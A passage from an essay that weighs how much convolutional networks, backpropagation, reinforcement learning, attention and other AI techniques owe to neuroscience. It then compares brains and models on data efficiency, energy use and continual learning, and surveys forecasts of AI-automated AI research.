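A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in the image, an engineering choice that did not come from the research on cat vision. A brain has no known way to copy the strength of one synapse to hundreds of others. Sharing weights makes the network much easier to train. Suppose a unit looks at a patch 5 pixels wide and 5 high. A 28-by-28 image has 576 such patches, so separate detectors would need 14,400 weights, while shared ones need only 25.

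Convolutional networks later became useful to neuroscientists. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks optimised only to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in the higher areas of a monkey's visual system better than earlier models did.

### Backpropagation

Nearly all of today's networks learn by backpropagation, which owes almost nothing to brain research. It is the chain rule from calculus, applied in an efficient order. Engineers used a form of it around 1960 to calculate the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. In 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the general method while studying how rounding errors build up in a calculation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that it could train networks with several layers.

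Rumelhart was a psychologist, and all three were interested in minds, but the procedure did not come from their knowledge of neurons. Biologists objected that brains probably could not use it. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, complained in 1989 that it would require neurons to send detailed error signals backwards along their axons. The backward pass also uses the same weights as the forward pass, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction and has no access to the strengths of synapses further on. Neuroscientists have since looked for ways a brain might do something similar. In 2016, for example, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that some networks can learn even when the backward pass uses fixed random weights.

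### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

Around 1900 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats got out faster with practice, and Thorndike concluded that animals tend to repeat actions that bring satisfaction. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner added a formula in which an animal learns from a reward only to the extent that the reward is surprising. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto built on this psychology, and in 1988 Sutton published a general account of temporal-difference learning. The program learns to predict future reward by correcting this error:

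δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the program's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ (gamma) makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ (delta) is positive when things turn out better than expected.

Suppose γ is 1 and a light always comes on shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the program predicts no juice, so the light produces no error and the juice produces an error of 1. After training, it predicts the juice as soon as the light comes on. Nothing predicts the light, so the error of 1 now occurs when the light comes on. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

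In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in motivation and learning. At first the neurons fired when the monkeys received juice. After training they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and they paused when the expected juice did not come. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the prediction error in Sutton's temporal-difference learning, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match in a well-known 1997 paper. By then Gerald Tesauro at IBM had already used temporal-difference learning to train a program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players.

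*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) traces reinforcement learning to both animal behaviour and neural activity, and cites the 1997 paper. The claim about behaviour is right, and observing a cat's behaviour requires no knowledge of its brain. The neural evidence came too late to have inspired the algorithm, though it may have encouraged people to keep working on it. *Crossing the Cleft* (Chance, Aimone and colleagues, 2020) notes that advances such as reinforcement learning often look closer to psychology and cognitive neuroscience, which deal with function at a fairly abstract level.

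AI research has continued to influence neuroscience. In 2017 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind had programs learn the whole range of rewards that might follow an action, rather than only the average, as earlier programs had. Three years later, another DeepMind team and its collaborators reported signs that dopamine neurons in mice do the same. Zador and colleagues list this among neuroscience-inspired ideas that have been implemented in AI, but the AI work was published first.

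### Replaying experience

In 2015 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that one program had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. The program stored its most recent million frames of play and trained on small random batches of them. The team described this method, known as experience replay, as "biologically inspired" because the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays recent experience during sleep.

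On the game Breakout, the full system scored about 317, while a version without replay scored about 10. Replay helps for a statistical reason. Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to the current situation and damages what it learned before. Replay trains the network on random batches that mix old situations with new ones.

Long-Ji Lin, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had introduced experience replay for robots and other learning programs by 1992. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published influential evidence of replay in sleeping rats in 1994. DeepMind could therefore have taken the technique from computer science alone. Neuroscience may still have influenced the team's decision to revive it, since Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and had studied the hippocampus.

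### Transformers and "attention"

Large language models are transformers, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer gives each word three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To represent a word in context, it multiplies that word's query with the key of each word available to it to get a score for each pair. It then converts the scores to percentages and uses them as weights to average the values. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", suppose that "it" scores 2 with "trophy", 1 with "suitcase" and 0 with "fit". If those were the only three words, the standard formula would give them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network's representation of "it" would be based mostly on "trophy".

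Researchers call this step attention. Zador and colleagues trace it to the principle that the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) is the report of the workshop that led to Zador's paper. It acknowledges that the transformer's version is rather abstract but compares it to how nearby circuits alter the cortex's response to a new sight.

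Dzmitry Bahdanau devised the immediate ancestor of the attention mechanism in 2014 for a translation program. He later recalled getting the idea from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. This was an observation about his own behavior, not a discovery in neuroscience. His supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, suggested the word "attention". Some earlier vision programs were closer to the brain, because they chose which part of an image to examine, and they may have made the idea easier to think of.

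The Transmitter gives several reasons to think transformers are very unlike brains. In psychology, attention depends on what a person expects or wants, while a transformer's attention calculates how strongly words relate to one another. Most operations in a neural network multiply activities by connection weights, but attention multiplies activities by each other, which would be awkward to do with neurons. A transformer also has no internal way to track time, so its designers have to attach a position to every word.

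The transformer, the most important design in current AI, succeeded partly by dropping recurrence, a feature of the brain. It replaced recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and resemble the brain more closely. A recurrent network reads a thousand words in a thousand steps, while a transformer can process them all at once in training, which suits graphics chips. Recurrent networks are also hard to train because the error signal tends to fade or explode as it travels back through many steps. If each step reduces the signal to 90% of its size, only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps.

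### Small parts with disputed origins

Networks also contain many smaller components that people have compared to parts of the brain. The suggested counterparts in the first two rows of this table come from Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of an online book, and the others come from The Transmitter's essay.

| Component | What it does | Suggested counterpart | Earlier or documented source |
|---|---|---|---|
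| ReLU | replaces negative totals with 0 | neurons cannot fire at a negative rate | a 1941 mathematical model of nerve networks |
| Softmax | turns scores into probabilities | neurons that suppress their neighbours | a formula from 19th-century physics |
| Dropout | switches off random units in training | synapses that fail to transmit | its inventors' paper cites a theory of why sex evolved |
| Regularisation | often keeps weights small | neurons that stabilise their own activity | methods that statisticians used by 1970 |

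There is a good case that ReLU came from the study of neurons. Without ReLU or another nonlinear step between layers, a deep network would be no more powerful than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The other three resemble the brain, but it is harder to show that neuroscience influenced them.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, shows how loose these comparisons can be. Fellous and colleagues trace it to complex cells in the visual cortex, while The Transmitter's essay connects it with neurons that inhibit their neighbours. The brain contains so many mechanisms that anyone looking for a counterpart to a useful operation will often find more than one.

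### What would have come later without brain research

Without neuroscience, backpropagation would probably have been ready at about the same time, since its inventors were working on other problems. Transformers needed no further brain research, although they are still networks with adjustable weights. Reinforcement learning might have taken longer without studies of animal behaviour, but engineers could also have developed it from other work. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already improved its evaluation of a position by comparing it with evaluations from later in the game.

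Without neuroscience, convolutional networks might have arrived a few years later. Engineers in the 1960s were already sliding small filters across images to find edges, and anyone trying to recognise a digit soon notices that it can appear anywhere in the image. The design has also turned out not to be essential. In 2020 Google researchers trained a transformer to classify photographs with almost no built-in assumptions about vision. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best of them after training on 300 million. The extra data made up for the missing assumptions, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

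Neural networks are the strongest candidate for an idea that AI would have developed much later without neuroscience, and the delay might well have been decades. Statisticians already had the mathematics of a single unit. The one-unit network from "Learning from examples instead of writing a specification" uses the same formula as logistic regression, which Joseph Berkson recommended in 1944 for measuring the effects of drug doses. But statisticians had little reason to connect thousands of such units in layers and expect intelligence. For long periods in the 1970s and again around 2000, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. Some researchers, including Hinton, kept working on them largely because they knew that brains work with something like adjustable connections.

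AI has taken a lot from neuroscience, but this does not support premise 3 much. The general fact that brains learn by changing connections encouraged Hinton, who did not need to know how they do it. Hubel and Wiesel's work, from around 1960, is the most recent brain research that clearly shaped the design of any of AI's main techniques. In the decades that followed, slow chips, small datasets and inadequate training methods held AI back.

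### Counting citations

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra measures the influence by counting how often researchers in one field cite papers from the other. He found that the connection is growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte writes that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery".

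According to a commentary on his analysis on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, citations may understate neuroscience's influence because people also carry ideas between the fields. This is a fair objection. Hinton studied experimental psychology, Sutton took his first degree in psychology, and Hassabis worked on human memory before he founded an AI company. What they learned could shape their AI research without being cited. Citations can also overstate influence, as when researchers cite the 1997 dopamine paper for an algorithm that predates it.

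The other commentary cites the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers and the many design choices in current AI that parallel supposed properties of the brain. The significance of the rising number depends on how fast the rest of the field is growing. If, hypothetically, brain-inspired papers rose from 100 to 500 a year while all AI papers rose from 1,000 to 50,000, the brain-inspired share would fall from 10% to 1%. More people would still be looking for useful ideas in the brain, but it matters more for premise 3 whether the most capable systems used what those people found. Parallels alone cannot show this, for the same reason that the resemblances in the table cannot.

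### The case for going back to the brain

In a 2022 paper, Zador and colleagues, including LeCun and Bengio, asked for new investment in "NeuroAI", research that joins the two fields. They conceded that much of machine learning was following its own path, built on decades-old findings about the brain, and that only a minority of AI researchers used modern neuroscience. They called this a missed opportunity. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" as a goal, which would compare machines with animals at what the animals do well. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. To reach this goal, they called for researchers trained in both fields, a large shared computing platform and more basic research on how brains compute.

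Some of their evidence soon went out of date. They wrote that no AI system had passed the Turing test and that language models were still very poor at some kinds of reasoning. Models have since passed a standard version of the test and proved long-open theorems, and their developers achieved this mostly with more computing power, more data and reinforcement learning. However, nobody has yet built an artificial beaver like the one they proposed.

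Zador himself has called transformers, the main exception to his account, "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain (quoted in Middlebrooks, 2024, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*). This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper, of which he is the first author, because it includes transformers among the leaps that began in neuroscience. The same paper also criticizes engineers for using neuroscience as "loose metaphor rather than specific mechanism", which seems to describe most of the history better than its opening claim does.

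The paper's argument about the future does not depend on that history. The paper grew out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. Zador and colleagues identify three weaknesses in current AI: it performs badly in the physical world, it does not keep learning as animals do, and it uses too much energy and data. They think that scaling is unlikely to fix these, and that neuroscientists can now offer much more exact guidance because they have complete wiring maps of a fly's brain and can record from thousands of neurons at once. Their twenty-year roadmap ends with a working computer model of the whole human brain and the nerves of the body.

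Even so, they do not claim that AI must wait for this. They write that present methods may well keep producing gains, and that their programme complements the industry's work by preparing other designs for when those methods reach their limits, "in three years or in fifteen". In the workshop report, Fellous and colleagues make the stronger claim that a generally intelligent agent probably needs a body. But engineers can give a machine a body, and let it learn from using it, without knowing how an animal's brain controls one.

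The Transmitter's essay predicts that the two fields will keep separating. Computer science advanced without neuroscience because brains are not the only things that can process information, and the essay applies the same reasoning to intelligence. AI will still borrow insights from neuroscience as they appear, but it may give neuroscience more than it gets back. The National Academies' *The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on a workshop, describes a more equal exchange, in which knowledge of the brain's architecture can inspire the design of machines while AI helps neuroscientists form theories and design experiments.

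The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo has worked in both AI and neuroscience, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford University. According to *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him in The Transmitter, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still make discoveries useful to AI in the long term. If so, AI developers can keep making progress while brain research catches up, and its results would improve systems that already work.

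## Where brains still do better than machines

Zador and colleagues listed data use, energy use and continual learning among the weaknesses of current AI. A weakness of this kind supports premise 3 of the waiting argument only if AGI requires fixing it and only brain research can fix it. If engineers can fix it without brain research, or pay for the extra data and electricity, AGI doesn't have to wait for neuroscience.

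### Words heard and words read

A person takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes in about 100,000 times as much language as a person does by adulthood.

Since 2023, researchers in a yearly contest called the BabyLM Challenge have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The main grammar test pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% with 10 million words and 86% with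 100 million. Individual adults score nearly 90%. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. They also hear each sentence once, while the models usually go through their text several times.

The models did much worse on rarer constructions. One trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of them, and even models trained on 50 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions. Training on speech to children worked about as well as training on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that models and children learn differently.

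Grammar is also easier for these models than understanding. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-weight Llama model on the grammar test, but all fell short of people on language understanding. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the best 2026 score for basic world knowledge in the 100-million-word track as 59.54%, where guessing would score 50%. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track on everyday physical common sense. The entries scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. The data gap was therefore still large in September 2026.

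Larger models need less data, but size alone cannot close the gap. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the loss of language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If developers split their computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as big without raising the loss. It would therefore need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

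But the formula describes one way of training, and until recently developers had little reason to use text sparingly. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) estimates that training data grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of good human data grows by about 3%. Researchers are now looking for ways to get more from the same text, and the following methods did not come from studying neurons. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, describes a method that trains a model to write new documents related to those it already has. It achieved up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes large gains from combining several models and from stronger penalties on overfitting.

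For common tasks, the data gap mainly makes AI more expensive. No employer would wait for a person to read every public program on GitHub before writing code, but a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The gap is more serious where examples are scarce, as in robotics or a job that only a few people do. Patel writes that companies employ hundreds of experts to produce examples of each skill they want a model to have. A trained model can learn a new notation or game from a few examples, but it normally loses what it learned when the session ends.

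### Twenty watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Comparing that with a data centre's power use is unfair, because the data centre serves millions of people at once. *More than MACs* (2025) compares the energy used per word instead. At a speaking rate of about 200 words a minute, the brain uses 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on standard Nvidia chips generally used less.

Some models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a query to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and over 33 for a long prompt to o3 at its highest setting. A brain uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds and 33 in about 100 minutes. Whether o3 uses more energy than a brain therefore depends on how long a person would need to solve the same problem.

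The fairest measure is energy used per task done well, which varies between AI systems. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found large differences in energy use even between models with similar scores. Of the 21 set-ups that gave the best results for the energy they used, 15 did not use extended reasoning.

The brain's clearest advantage is how little energy it uses in training. A brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 310,000 megawatt-hours to train its Grok 4 model, or nearly 100,000 times as much. But every person has to learn separately, whereas a company can copy a trained model. If copies of Grok 4 did the work of 100,000 people, the training energy per worker would be about the same as for a person.

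Energy use would make AGI more expensive but would not prevent it. If a machine used a thousand times as much energy as a brain on a job that takes a person 27 hours, it would need 540 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $54, far less than most skilled people earn in 27 hours. Efficiency matters more for battery-powered robots and for the number of copies of a model that the world's power stations can supply.

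### Learning without losing old skills

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights store both skills, and training on new examples changes them to lower the loss on those examples only.

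Developers mostly avoid the problem by not changing a model's weights after training. The model can still keep notes, search old conversations or reread a long record of its work. This can help a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But notes work better for facts and plans than for tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

Other methods protect old skills while the weights change. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to make more use of distant clues in a text, while also training it to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary passages. Both models trained this way did better overall than the same model after ordinary further training. In controlled tasks, they also found that a network's score on familiar items could recover even when it still couldn't apply the skill to new ones, so a test that reuses old questions can miss some forgetting.

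These models were tiny, and nobody has shown that such methods would let a leading model learn on the job for years. Of the three gaps, this one is the most likely to block AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires long-term memory storage, and an employee who never got better with practice would be of limited use in many jobs. Developers might be able to close even this gap by paying for frequent retraining. Neuroscience may not provide a solution soon, because neuroscientists do not know how the brain determines which synapses to change.

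### A teacher inside the brain

Adam Marblestone makes the most developed case that AI lacks something neuroscience could supply. He runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that AI researchers have neglected the brain's loss functions. A language model has one simple loss for most of its training. The brain may have evolved many, for different regions and stages of childhood, which together act as a curriculum.

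Marblestone relies on Byrnes's theory that most of the brain learns from scratch. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone calls that part the learning system and the hypothalamus and brainstem the steering system. The steering system is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning system, such as rewards for food, play and company.

A fixed system of this kind has an obvious difficulty. People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but evolution could not have built in the concept of a scientist. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone's example of a spider shows how they would work:

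1. A small dark shape moves quickly towards someone. The superior colliculus, a visual area that works largely by instinct, detects it, and the steering system makes the person flinch.
2. A Thought Assessor receives signals from the cortex. It learns to predict the flinch from what was active there just beforehand.
3. The neurons that represent spiders turn out to be useful for this prediction, so their connections to the assessor survive while useless ones weaken.
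4. Later a friend says "there's a spider on your back". The words activate the same neurons, the assessor predicts a flinch, and the person is frightened without having seen anything.

The steering system doesn't need to represent the meaning of the word "spider". Byrnes predicts that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these assessors, mostly in and around a region called the striatum, each trained by its own signal.

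### Evidence and objections

Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This might be because a learning system could be fairly uniform, while the built-in circuits that guide its learning would need many specialized parts. However, these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway.

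Songbirds provide better evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. So at least one kind of brain calculates a complicated reward from something it has learned, and changes the calculation depending on the situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of their learning centre, as we would expect if the theory is right.

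None of this tests whether such signals explain why people learn from so little data. Marblestone thinks they may, but calls Byrnes's theory "very speculative" and expects that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes doubts that rewards account for much of the gap in data efficiency, according to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He thinks the main missing piece is a way of learning a model of the world and planning with it. He is interested in the steering system mostly because it bears on what a future AI would want, and so whether it would be safe.

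The LessWrong post's main objection is that the comparison between people and machines is unfair. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after some 17 years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge matters by altering a simple video game. When they disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters, players took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Much of people's apparent talent for learning the original game therefore came from what they already knew.

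Patel's essay argues that the amount of sensory data people take in cannot be the whole explanation, because blind and deaf people take in far less and are just as intelligent. It also argues that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model's weights, so evolution cannot have done the pretraining in that sense. Evolution could have supplied good loss functions, which take up much less space. The appeal to evolution is therefore partly compatible with Marblestone's theory, since he also thinks evolution contributed a great deal and is proposing what it contributed.

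In his reply to the post, Byrnes accepts that driving lessons build on years of experience, but says no existing general learning program could spend 18 years on videos, books and simulated worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of a current program would manage something similar after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that experiment, which would do more to settle the dispute than another comparison of word counts.

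Results from Atari games favour Byrnes's emphasis on planning over Marblestone's on rewards. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, became the first program to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of a common test. But on the slowest game it needed 78 billion frames, more than 40 years of play. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play it beat the human score on the typical game in a smaller set, though it still did badly on some games that need long exploration. The programs' curiosity and planning resemble things animals do, but AI researchers developed them without a map of the hypothalamus.

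### Who is betting on the brain

The Astera Institute, a California research foundation that employs Byrnes, has started a neuroscience project based on the work of Doris Tsao, who studies vision. Marblestone says Tsao has ideas for vision systems that need less training because they are built on the assumption that surfaces enclose objects and can hide one another.

Investors have put large sums into companies that treat the brain as proof that machines could learn from less data or use less energy. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that wants to train models on far less data, raised $180 million in January 2026. Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers as energy-efficient as a brain. Neither company's plan depends on a complete theory of the brain, and the size of an early investment is weak evidence of whether an idea will work.

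Training AI on brain recordings has had modest results. In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained an image classifier to organise pictures partly as a mouse's visual cortex does, and it coped better with noisy images. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a model of the first stage of a monkey's visual cortex at the front of a network, which made the network harder to fool. Meta and others are now building larger models of brain activity, but mainly to predict that activity. So far, using brain data has not enabled any network to learn from as little data as humans do.

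### AI research done by AI

The opposing view is that AI research will produce the missing ideas, and that AI will do more and more of that research. According to Patel's essay, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the data problem.

In one small example, a machine has already been at least competitive with people at a problem that supposedly requires brain science. On 8 September 2026 the top entry in BabyLM's 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University that read the literature, designed the experiments and analysed the results. Its model averaged 42.25 over nine measures, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The lead is narrow, and another entry did slightly better on the language tasks alone.

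METR used internal data to study the effect on a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Inventing a way to learn continually is also less well specified than most of the tasks METR measured.

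The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied mainly on an estimate of this kind when it moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

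The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that AI improving AI will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He had argued earlier that adding researchers, human or artificial, helps less if the computing power for their experiments does not also grow.

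None of these forecasts treats neuroscience as a limit. They differ on how far automated research can speed itself up, and a discovery about neurons would affect that speedup only if it gave AI researchers a method they could not find themselves. Some earlier forecasts used the brain, but only as a point of comparison. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, for example, estimated how much computing power AGI might need partly from how much the brain seems to use. Even Byrnes, who thinks language models will not lead to AGI, expects AI researchers to arrive at a brain-like design through their own work.
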